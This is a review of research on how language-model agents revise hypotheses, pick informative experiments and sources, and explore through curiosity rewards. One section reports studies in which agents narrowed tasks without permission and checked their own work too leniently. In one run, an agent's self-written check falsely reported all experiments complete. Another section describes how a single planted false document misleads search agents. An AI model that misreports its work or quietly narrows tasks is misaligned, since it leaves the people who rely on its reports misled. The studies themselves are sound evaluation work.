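Enough contrary evidence should overturn even a strong belief. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a belief, and each contrary result is ten times as probable if the belief is false. After one contrary result, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour. After three they are even, and after four they are 10 to 1 against. This calculation assumes that the results are independent. Four readings from the same faulty cable provide little more evidence than one. Zhang and Li gave their agents one edited data set at a time, so we can't tell whether the agents would have changed their minds by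 the fourth contrary result. An experimenter could find out by giving agents several independent data sets that all contradict the textbook.

### Early commitment and lenient checking

Agents can also cling to ideas that no textbook supports. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for hidden formulas, such as A + B/C, that combined three to five variables using only basic arithmetic. The agent set the values of the variables, saw the result and proposed a formula. Without examples or guidance, the best model, GPT-4o, found 16% of the 174 formulas.

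The agents often changed several variables at once. If A and B both change and the result doubles, the agent can't tell which was responsible. The researchers labelled the steps of three models by hand and found that only 22% of experiments changed a single variable.

The agents also tended to stay close to their first hypothesis. Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of the runs in which it proposed more than one. Both Qwen models often added a number to a formula when they needed a different formula. Knežević and colleagues suggest that this may be confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting what one already believes. But the models might have been unable to generate a better hypothesis, which would produce the same behaviour.

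The researchers then guided the agents through a fixed cycle in which they changed one variable at a time, described its effect, proposed a formula and learned whether it was right. The share of experiments that changed a single variable rose to 92%. Llama 3.3's success rate rose from 13% to 25%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 16% to 20%. Good experiments evidently weren't enough, because the agents still had to work out the formula from the results. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and much of what was difficult for them may be easy for current ones.

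Newer agents working on harder problems have a related weakness. They accept their own work too easily. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, nearly all from US national laboratories. One of each paper's authors proposed the direction and set the conditions for success. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were that the paper didn't match its code or that its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, though it was also the judge.

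Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but settled for a weaker solution or wrote the shortfall up as a limitation. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. Fable then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but copied the list of expected experiments from the launch script. The check therefore had the same omission as the script, much as OPERA's second measurement shared a fault with the first. It reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Fable also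 relied on this program in later reviews.

In another run, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that its method had missed an efficiency target and had done worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It had already made substantial attempts to improve the method, and it then wrote the paper around these results. Reporting the failure was honest, and abandoning a method is sometimes right, but the scientist had asked for a method that met the target, and the agents had no time limit.

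### Whether it helps to write beliefs down

KEKADA could not overlook a failed prediction, because it had to record an expectation before every experiment. Several researchers have tried to impose similar discipline on language models. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduce the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that keeps a permanent register of an agent's hypotheses. The agent gives each hypothesis an initial probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, the agent must first certify that the result is trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if the probability is at most 0.2.

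In tests of the protocol, GPT-5.5 investigated which crystal structures are favored under a fixed computer model of atomic forces, and why. In one case, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing and marked it as refuted. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, but later lowered that to 0.18 and marked it as refuted too. A reader can follow every step in the register, which would be difficult with an ordinary log.

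An agent with planning tools instead of the register spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. This contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because the register more or less requires belief updates and the planning agent had nowhere to record them. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared only three runs of each agent and do not report whether the agent with the register reached better answers.

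The agent also sets its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so a lenient agent could produce records that look flawless. Every hypothesis with an initial probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested them severely enough.

In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) require hypotheses to make predictions that a computer can calculate. Each hypothesis is a structural causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others, the equations that relate them, and the hidden factors involved. The agent keeps several rival models and uses each to predict an experiment's result before running the experiment. When a prediction fails, the agent records the pattern that the model missed and makes the smallest change to the model that would account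 for it. It then tests the revised model against all the earlier results and discards it if it contradicts any of them.

In one simulated world, the agent first proposed a force that weakens in proportion to distance. This overestimated the force at intermediate distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a term that makes the force weaken faster. By round 59 it had also corrected the remaining errors at short range and reached the true law.

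In one of the tests, on the 22 worlds of DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 with a single attempt passed 56% of the time using EvoSCM and 7% using the ordinary scaffold. Wiemann and colleagues had measured 22% for the same model, so the 7% may understate what it can do unaided, but 56% is far above both. A gain this large suggests that the 1.5% in the trace study reflects the similarity of the two scaffolds it compared more than a general limit on what scaffolds can do.

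Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The scores below measure the quality of the agent's explanations.

| Version, all using GPT-5.5 | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1% |
| Agent rewrites its models freely instead of making targeted changes | 70.7% |
| One model instead of several rivals | 63.3% |
| Ordinary scaffold | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses written in prose | 48.2% |
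| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

When the agent wrote its hypotheses in prose, it did no better than with the ordinary scaffold. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from models that a computer can run and experiments that can tell them apart. The rules for revising the models added only about four points. All of EvoSCM's tests were simulations, where experiments are easy to run and a true answer exists.

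*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) is a much less encouraging case. Agents designed an algorithm for finding motifs, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. In every round, the agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a numerical score, write the code, test it and reconcile the result with the prediction. The resulting algorithm outperformed STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

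Smith then tried to find out which steps were responsible for the results, running ten versions of the procedure ten times each with GLM-4.7. The full procedure scored 0.79 on average. A minimal loop, which gave the agent only the problem, the means of evaluation and its last attempt, averaged 0.89. Taking the best of 15 independent attempts would be expected to score about 0.85, using roughly a seventh as many tokens as the full procedure.

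The minimal loop's lead disappeared on data that the agents had not trained against. The best algorithm from the full procedure scored 0.877 on that data, compared with 0.874 for the best from the minimal loop and 0.876 for the best from the unconnected attempts, so the full procedure cost more without a meaningful improvement.

The agents also did not learn from their failed predictions, although they repeatedly recorded the mismatch between expectation and result. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the agent's predicted range. Most of the misses were below it, and the predictions did not improve during a run. Removing the prediction step did no harm.

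Smith concludes that agents of this kind sample and recombine what they learned in training rather than reason their way to new knowledge. That may be true of motif discovery, on which researchers have been publishing algorithms for three decades. But the study covers only one model and one problem, and it scores the algorithms without directly measuring whether the agents revised their beliefs.

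Explicit hypotheses helped agents in DiscoverPhysics but not in Smith's study. This may be because the worlds in DiscoverPhysics have unfamiliar laws, so an agent there has to learn from its experiments. The form of the hypotheses could also explain the difference. Smith's agents wrote theirs in prose, and prose hypotheses did not help in EvoSCM either.

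## Choosing the most informative next test or source

EvoSCM's explanations were much worse when it picked its experiments at random. To choose better than at random, an agent needs a way to compare tests before it runs them. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it provides. He derived his measure from Claude Shannon's work on information, and he assumed that the purpose of experiments is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions.

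### Expected information gain

Applied to hypotheses, entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about which one is true. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 once the agent is certain. The expected information gain (EIG) of a test is the agent's entropy now, minus the entropy it expects to have left after seeing the result:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y|x) × H(θ|x, y)

Here x is the test, y is a possible result, θ is the unknown hypothesis and H is entropy. The sum runs over all possible results. The same quantity can take another form, with a sum over hypotheses:

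EIG(x) = H(y|x) − Σ P(θ) × H(y|θ, x)

This is how uncertain the agent is about the result, minus how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew which hypothesis was true.

Take an agent with two equally likely explanations for a strange result and three tests to choose from.

| Test | Chance of a positive result under explanation 1 | Under explanation 2 | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty if the truth were known | Gain |
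|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9928 bits | 0.9855 bits | 0.0073 bits |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A positive result on test A raises the agent's belief in explanation 1 from 50% to 90%. A positive result on test B raises it only to 55%, and test C is a coin flip whose result doesn't change that belief. The agent is equally unsure how A and C will turn out. If it chose the test whose result it could least predict, it would have no reason to prefer A to C, and it would prefer C to B.

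Differences in computing time can reverse the ranking. If A takes a day and B takes a minute, then B provides about 0.44 bits an hour and A about 0.02. Each repeat of B adds slightly less information as the agent becomes more certain, but about 110 runs with independent errors would provide as much information as A, in under two hours.

Equal amounts of information can also differ in how useful they are. An agent that will rerun an experiment whatever happens gains nothing useful by testing whether the rerun is necessary. Lindley's measure doesn't account for this because it leaves out decisions.

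### Active-learning rules and where they fail

In active learning, a system chooses which data to obtain next. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives three rules for choosing data, which differ in what the data should be informative about. Three rules in use today differ in a similar way.

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest rule. The system predicts the result of every candidate test and picks the one it is least sure about. For yes-or-no results, this is the test whose predicted probability of a "yes" is closest to one half. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) notes that, for such results, the rule picks the same test as maximizing expected information gain if the hypothesis fully determines the answer. If it doesn't, the rule may choose test C. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues,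 2025) gives the example of asking about someone's taste in ice cream to find out which films they like. The answer is hard to predict but provides no information about their taste in films.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses several models that all fit the data so far. Each model predicts the result of a candidate test. BALD scores the test by taking the entropy of the average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions. The score is high when the predictions are confident but contradict each other, as with test A. It is zero for test C, because both explanations give the same 50/50 odds.

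BALD values information about any part of the model, including parts that have no bearing on the agent's question. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) counts only information that improves predictions about cases the agent cares about. For each such case x*, with unknown outcome y*, the system works out how much the test would reduce its uncertainty about y*, then averages over the cases:

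EPIG(x) = average over x* of [H(y*|x*) − Σ P(y|x) × H(y*|x*, x, y)]

An agent might want to know whether a training method works on large models and have two tests available. One is always right about whether the method works on tiny models, and the other is right 90% of the time about whether it works on large ones. If success on tiny models is unrelated to success on large ones, and the method is equally likely to work or fail at each size, the tiny-model test scores higher under BALD because it provides 1 bit of information, compared with 0.53 for the large-model test. Under EPIG, the tiny-model test scores zero, so the agent would run the large-model test.

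The same difference matters for outliers. Models that fit the existing data may make very different predictions for a learning rate a thousand times higher than usual, because they have no data near it. Uncertainty sampling and BALD are then likely to choose that setting, although the result may reveal little about the settings people use. EPIG avoids this if the agent has listed sensible target cases.

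All of these rules assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness. An agent that assumes a straight-line relationship will learn most about the slope by measuring at the two ends of the range, so it will take no measurements in the middle, where it might have discovered that the relationship is curved.

The agent will also skip any test for which all its listed explanations predict the same result, because the calculated gain is zero. But only such a test could show that all the explanations are wrong, so it seems sensible to reserve a small part of the budget for these tests.

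The rules can also fail because they evaluate only the next step. For example, an agent may need to find out whether two laboratories used the same version of a data set, when each was equally likely to have used version 1 or version 2. Reading one laboratory's report provides no information about whether the versions match, but reading both settles the question. An agent that scores one report at a time would give each a value of zero and read neither.

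### Language models that choose their questions

BED-LLM applies expected information gain to the game of 20 Questions. In each turn, the language model goes through these steps:

1. It lists people or things that could be the answer, discards any that contradict earlier replies, and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. It proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question and each possible answer to the game, it estimates the probability of a "yes".
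4. The program calculates the gain from these probabilities and asks the best question.
5. It adds the reply to the record and starts again.

In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the program has to identify a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European has a gain of 0.80 bits (0.97 − 0.17), because the candidates split fairly evenly and the answer is usually clear for each one. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.01 bits (0.89 − 0.88), because although the answer is nearly as hard to predict, knowing who he was would barely help the program predict it.

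The researchers tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second language model answered the questions. These are the success rates with GPT-4o.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Ask it to reason in writing first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Choose the question with the least predictable reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
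| Let the model choose from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Calculate the gain, but skip the check against earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across all the models tested, BED-LLM succeeded 37.4 percentage points more often than simply asking the model for a question. The fall from 93% to 25% on animals shows how much success depends on the list of hypotheses. Without the check, models often proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out and put too much confidence in a few answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may need less help. The game also suits the method, since most questions have clear answers and each uses one turn. The improvement was smaller when the task was to learn a user's taste in films.

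A model can also learn to ask good questions without running the calculation each time. Li and colleagues wrote a small Bayesian program that chooses questions by expected gain, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the program's questions and written beliefs. The model's success rate on puzzles about hidden electronic circuits rose from 0% to 93%, and the average number of attempts it needed in a word-guessing game fell from 32 to 3.4. But the skill did not transfer to a type of task left out of training, so the model seems to have learned good questions for particular games rather than a general way to choose them.

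### Language models that design experiments

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models choose informative experiments when nobody does the calculation for them. It has ten simulated environments based on real scientific models. In one, the agent chooses an age and learns how long a dugong (a marine mammal) is at that age. In another, it offers a simulated person a smaller reward now or a larger one later and sees which they choose.

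Since each environment is a known probabilistic model, the experimenters can estimate the information gain from any experiment. They draw possible values for the hidden parameters, simulate a result from each, and compare how probable the result is under those values with how probable it is on average across possible values. The agent's regret is the difference between the highest gain among 100 random experiments and the gain from the experiment it chose.

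GPT-4o had the lowest regret of six models, all from early 2025 or before. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite higher regret, so a model can predict well without choosing informative experiments. After ten experiments, models that had not been told what the data were about often did better than models that had. In some cases, a model that had this information made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the origin, and kept it despite later results.

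Gandhi and colleagues also let GPT-4o write statistical models and fit them to the data, but this did not reliably help. GPT-4o tended to choose models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) instead have Claude Opus 5.5 propose equations, while a numerical program fits them, weighs them against each other and picks the next experiment by expected gain. The program also shows where each equation's predictions go wrong, so that Claude can propose new ones. In one run, the true equation was missing from the initial list and more data alone could not have added it, but Claude had proposed it by the ninth observation.

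To see which part of the work the program does better than Claude, Yuh and colleagues gave Claude 20 observations and 12 candidate equations, one of them correct. On BoxingGym, Claude identified the correct equation 18.5% of the time and the program did so 63% of the time. But Claude did better on a benchmark of altered physical laws, with 90% to the program's 79%. Across four benchmarks, the program chose and fitted equations whose predictions had less than a quarter of the error of Claude's direct predictions.

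On simulated force laws, choosing experiments by expected gain reduced the error much faster than random choice at first, but random choice nearly caught up by the end, so the method mostly saved time. On chemical reactions, the advantage lasted. All of these tests were simulations, so they don't show how well the method works with real laboratory equipment.

### Whether a model's probabilities are good enough

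An estimate of expected information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If an agent wrongly assigns test B the same reliability as test A, it will value test B at 0.53 bits instead of 0.007.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) checked such probabilities against published biological results. A typical hypothesis is that a given drug reduces the activity of a given gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

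Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one as more probable about three times in four. But when Igoe and colleagues scored the models' probabilities by their average squared difference from the truth (1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one), neither model did significantly better than always answering 50%.

The models' probabilities were generally too low, partly because the researchers had balanced the data so that half the hypotheses were true, which the models had no way to know. Telling the models to start from 50% improved the probabilities modestly but made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

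The models also overreacted to evidence. Qwen3, an older open model, changed its beliefs roughly eight times as much as the outcomes justified when it answered without reasoning first. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. An agent that overreacts equally to every test may still rank the tests correctly, but it will become certain too soon and stop testing before it should.

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities and called the result Ibis0. They then had several systems choose which of 16 experiments to reveal first. Using Ibis0 to calculate each experiment's expected gain, and choosing on that basis, yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that picked an experiment without this calculation and 0.023 for random choice. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it picked without the calculation, so its probabilities helped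 only when they were used explicitly.

The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers measured information with a version of Ibis0, which could favour a method that relies on Ibis0. When they tracked how quickly belief in the right answer rose, choosing experiments by calculation worked only slightly better than letting Opus 5 choose them. They also assumed that every experiment costs the same.

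So these models' raw probabilities are not reliable enough to use unchecked, at least in biology. Filtering the hypotheses, fitting them numerically and training for accuracy have each helped in at least one setting.

### Choosing among twenty documents

Reading a document is a kind of test, since the agent doesn't know beforehand what it will find. To choose among twenty documents on whether a training method works, an agent could first skim the titles and abstracts. For each document, it would estimate the chance of a favourable report if the method works and the chance if it doesn't, use these to calculate the expected information gain, and divide by the reading time.

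An independent replication might report success 90% of the time if the method works and 20% if it doesn't. If the agent initially gives the method a 50% chance of working, reading the replication is expected to provide 0.40 bits of information about whether it works. A paper by the method's inventors might report success 98% of the time if the method works and 90% even if it doesn't, so reading it is expected to provide only 0.02 bits. A news article that repeats a paper the agent has already read adds no information.

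After reading each document, the agent updates its belief and recalculates the value of the remaining options, which depends on what it has read. The table shows this for independent replications of equal reliability.

| Read so far | Belief that the method works | Value of the next replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.40 bits |
| One success | 82% | 0.26 bits |
| Two successes | 95% | 0.08 bits |
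| One success and one failure | 36% | 0.36 bits |

An agent that stops when no remaining document is worth 0.1 bits would stop after two successful replications, with most of the pile unread. If the second replication had failed, the agent would have kept reading. The conflicting results might also suggest a new hypothesis, such as that the method works only on small models. The best thing to read next could then be the raw data from both replications, even if that was never on the list.

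The agent has to guess these probabilities from abstracts, and replications that used the same code would provide less evidence than the table indicates. The stopping rule also considers only one step ahead, so the agent could stop before reading two reports that would settle the question only if read together.

### How literature-search agents choose and stop

Literature-search agents mostly use simpler substitutes for expected gain. In *IntrAgent* (2026), the agent ranks the sections of a paper by how likely they are to answer the question, then reads them in that order and can check along the way whether it has enough information. The order is sensible, but the agent doesn't revise it based on what it reads. The agent in *Assembling the CREW* (2026) makes a new choice at each step. Its instructions are to pick the section that "adds the most new knowledge" and to avoid any paper whose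 themes its notes already mostly cover.

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) bases the decision to stop mainly on how many new documents each search finds. If the number has fallen, a controller either redirects the agent or stops it. *MagTrace* (2026) describes an agent that searches for reports of magnetic order in materials. Once it has recorded one kind of order, it stops after three rounds in a row without finding another.

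However, new material is not always informative. A search could keep finding new documents that are irrelevant to the question, and a document that covers familiar ground could be the replication that settles it. These designs also show only what engineers tell agents to do, not the order in which agents read when they choose for themselves.

The evidence about when agents stop searching is better. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes failed and returned paragraphs on unrelated topics. The agents recognised useless results at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it answered only one of those questions at that point. When the experimenters made it answer then, it got 114 right.

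The agents didn't know at first that they had only eight actions, so continuing was not unreasonable. But when the instructions stated the limit, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. When the experimenters doubled the limit, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more successful. A stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. The rule worked when the scaffold enforced it, leaving the agent no option but to answer after five useless results. This raised Haiku's average success from 50% to 60%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

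Other agents stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that SeekBench found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stopped exploring LongChang's rooms long before its limit. Stopping too early and stopping too late could have the same cause if agents decide when to stop by habit or by the number of turns instead of by how useful another search would be.

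### Conflicting sources

Conflicts between sources are common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-ended factual questions turn up contradictory evidence even when the question is clear, and another that models often ignore the conflict and answer too confidently.

*DRNOISE* (2026) measures how much damage a single false document can do. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components. The experimenters then add a short trade review that names a different company, and leave everything else unchanged.

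Across 100 tasks like this, the added document reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96% to 26%, of GPT-5.4 from 82% to 16%, and of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. In most of the new errors, the agent gave the document's false answer. Agents that adopted it tended to search less and look at fewer records. Telling agents to verify their answers helped but did not restore their accuracy.

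A simple model in the paper shows why a larger search budget may not help. Suppose that refuting the false answer takes m more searches, and that the agent gives up with probability s before each one. It will then adopt the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If s is 0.3 and m is 4, this comes to 76%, however many searches the agent has left.

Calculating expected gain would not necessarily help such an agent. If it is almost certain that the trade review is correct, it will calculate that checking the records would gain it almost nothing. It first has to recognise that a short summary with no evidence behind it could easily be wrong.

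In *MagTrace*, if the agent's answer contains two disputed magnetic orders that cannot both be right, the scaffold gives it one more search and one more round of reading. This matches the table above, where a disagreement raises the value of another source. But the rule applies only if the model marks the orders as disputed, which it may fail to do. In *DRNOISE*, some agents gave the false answer even after their searches had returned the records that refuted it.

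## Curiosity rewards and training models to explore

Developers can use prompts and scaffolds to steer an agent towards informative tests, but they can also train it to explore. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. The reward is usually for completing a task, so the agent gets none for investigating something that turns out not to help. A curiosity reward is one the agent generates for itself when it encounters or learns something new, whatever its task.

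### Rewarding prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward goes back at least to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The agent has a model of its environment, which predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the agent's action a. The agent then receives

reward = −log P(s′ | s, a)

which is the surprisal of what happened. Under this reward, the agent seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict. As its model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

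Some things never become predictable, however. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so it will go on earning reward for watching them, although they make no difference to it. Their solution was to train a neural network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken in between. Such a network can ignore the leaves, because they reveal nothing about the action. The agent then predicts the network's description of the next image, φ(s′), instead of the image itself:

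reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a constant that sets the size of the reward. With no other reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

This reward would work poorly for some research. Training a network only to infer the agent's actions does little to make it represent anything the agent did not cause, such as the radiation Penzias and Wilson found, which did not depend on what they did to their antenna.

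Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent predicts. A network with fixed, random weights turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x), and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has met:

reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network reproduces these arbitrary numbers well only for images similar to those it has trained on, so its error shows how unfamiliar an image is. The researchers tested this error as a curiosity reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with only the curiosity reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. The best agent, which also received the game's points, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished it.

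Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the environment, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and a learning process that fails to find the best model. They want to reward only the first. Their fixed network is deterministic and simple enough for the second network to imitate, which removes the second and third causes.

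But an investigator has good reason to care about the third, since a model that doesn't fit the observations may be wrong. The reward from a random network measures novelty, but an anomaly can look familiar. In the log of the robot that never touched its target, episode 1,280 looked much like the first, so an agent with this reward would have earned almost nothing for examining it.

### The noisy-TV problem and learning progress

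An agent rewarded for surprisal has the noisy-TV problem. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) show that for an ideal Bayesian agent, average surprisal is the expected information gain plus the noise that learning cannot remove, so the reward gives both equal weight.

Schmidhuber's other proposal of 1991 was to reward learning progress, which is how much better the agent predicts an observation after learning from it:

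reward = log P(s′ | s, a, new model) − log P(s′ | s, a, old model)

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later included this kind of reward in a classification of ways to motivate robots. As *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises it, the reward can be proportional to the improvement in the robot's predictions. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) describes such an agent as seeking "the steepness of the learning curve".

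Suppose an agent spends an hour on each of three activities. The table gives its average error on new observations, in bits, before and after each hour.

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static on a 1,000-pixel screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Doing a task it has mastered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Doing a task it can learn | 5 | 3 | 2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching static because it can never learn to predict it. Rewarding learning progress instead will lead the agent to choose a task it can learn, then leave that task once its predictions stop improving.

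Schmidhuber also expressed this idea in terms of compression. An observer that learns to predict data better can describe them more briefly. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) proposes rewarding an agent for actions that lead to regularities it did not know but can learn quickly, and suggests calling an unusually large gain in compression a discovery.

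A reward based on how quickly predictions improve gives a problem that is too hard for the agent right now the same score as random static. An hour spent on an advanced proof may not improve a beginner's predictions at all, even if the proof would be the most valuable thing to understand. The agent would have to return to it after learning the prerequisites.

Learning progress is also hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. A year later, Burda and colleagues avoided measuring it because the existing methods required a lot of computation and were difficult to scale.

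### Whether language-model agents are curious

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that the field has borrowed the word "curiosity" from this tradition without the mechanism that gave it meaning. In their view, agents built on language models sample but are not curious, because the model's weights stay fixed while it works. Varying the randomness of its output, generating many answers or retrieving documents changes the model's input or how software samples from it, but not the function that maps text to predictions.

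They set five requirements for a curious agent and propose behavioural tests for four of them.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Improve those predictions during the current investigation | Check that error on new cases falls more than for an agent that did not see the observations |
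| Choose actions for what they should teach | Offer actions of similar value to the task, and check that the agent prefers the informative one but loses this preference when the curiosity signal is removed |
| Keep the improvement after the context window is cleared | Clear the context, and check that accuracy survives if the agent keeps its stored state but not if that is erased too |
| Choose what to investigate | None proposed |

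The fifth requirement applies only to open-ended curiosity. An agent that investigates a question someone else set can be curious by meeting the first four.

Amayuelas and colleagues then apply the requirements to existing systems. CDE and CoVo, two methods for training models to reason, fail the first requirement because their curiosity bonuses depend on how unusual the model's own writing is. Reflexion stores an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager builds a library of code that worked. Both have memory, but neither scores predictions about the environment, so neither can choose actions to improve those predictions. The AI Scientist, AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and CORAL conduct long and productive searches, but they fail the fifth requirement because people supply the problem.

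They cite WorldLLM as a system that meets the first four requirements. They also approve of SENSEI, which learns a model of its environment and explores where that model's predictions are uncertain. No system fully meets the fifth requirement. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it chooses its own questions, though only about data sets that people provide.

One counter-view is that a language model already updates its beliefs as it reads. Its predictions change with every observation added to its context, which earlier research has interpreted as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning within the context window can satisfy the first two requirements, with some limits, but argue that it does not by itself satisfy the other two. The agent still chooses its actions to complete the task, not to improve its predictions, and it loses whatever it has learned when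 the observations leave the context.

The point about memory is reasonable, although an agent that writes its conclusions to a file could pass the fourth test. The point about actions is a claim about behaviour, and a model's having fixed weights doesn't prove it. A fixed function can take a history of observations and return the most informative next action. BED-LLM does almost exactly this for 20 Questions by calculating expected information gain, without changing any weights.

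GPT-6 Astra also appeared to act in order to learn in LongChang, when it postponed a planned collision to find out why the red ball had started moving. One episode isn't enough to pass the third test, but it is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to detect. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that if the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model lacks it. That conclusion is better supported than their stronger headline claim.

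### Rewarding what a model learns

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built their system for a text game in which water makes seeds grow, plants feed small herbivores, and it takes two plants to feed a large one. The system has three parts:

- the Statistician, a small language model, predicts the result of each action, with a set of written hypotheses in its prompt;
- the Scientist, which uses the same language model, proposes new hypotheses, and the program keeps those that make the observed results more probable (and occasionally keeps a worse set, so that the search does not get stuck);
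- the Experimenter, a small neural network, chooses actions and receives a curiosity reward based on the Statistician's predictions.

The researchers compared three curiosity rewards. The first was prediction error, and the second was the absolute change in the log probability of a result when the hypotheses changed, which rewards the agent whether the Statistician improves or gets worse. The third averaged this change over six types of event that the researchers defined by hand. The scores below show how much the hypotheses improved the Statistician's predictions over a run. Zero means no improvement, and 1 would be perfect prediction.

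| How the Experimenter chose actions | Moving | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| For prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| For learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| For learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| By a fixed rule that matched the mix of events in the test | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

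Learning progress, the better reward in theory, did worse than random choice on everything except moving. Estimates of progress from single events were noisy, and the agent collected mostly ordinary movements. Prediction error did well partly because the game suits it. Each action has a definite result, so there are no random outcomes to attract the agent. The most complicated events also have the longest descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. Levy and colleagues do not expect this link between complexity and prediction error to hold in more complex environments.

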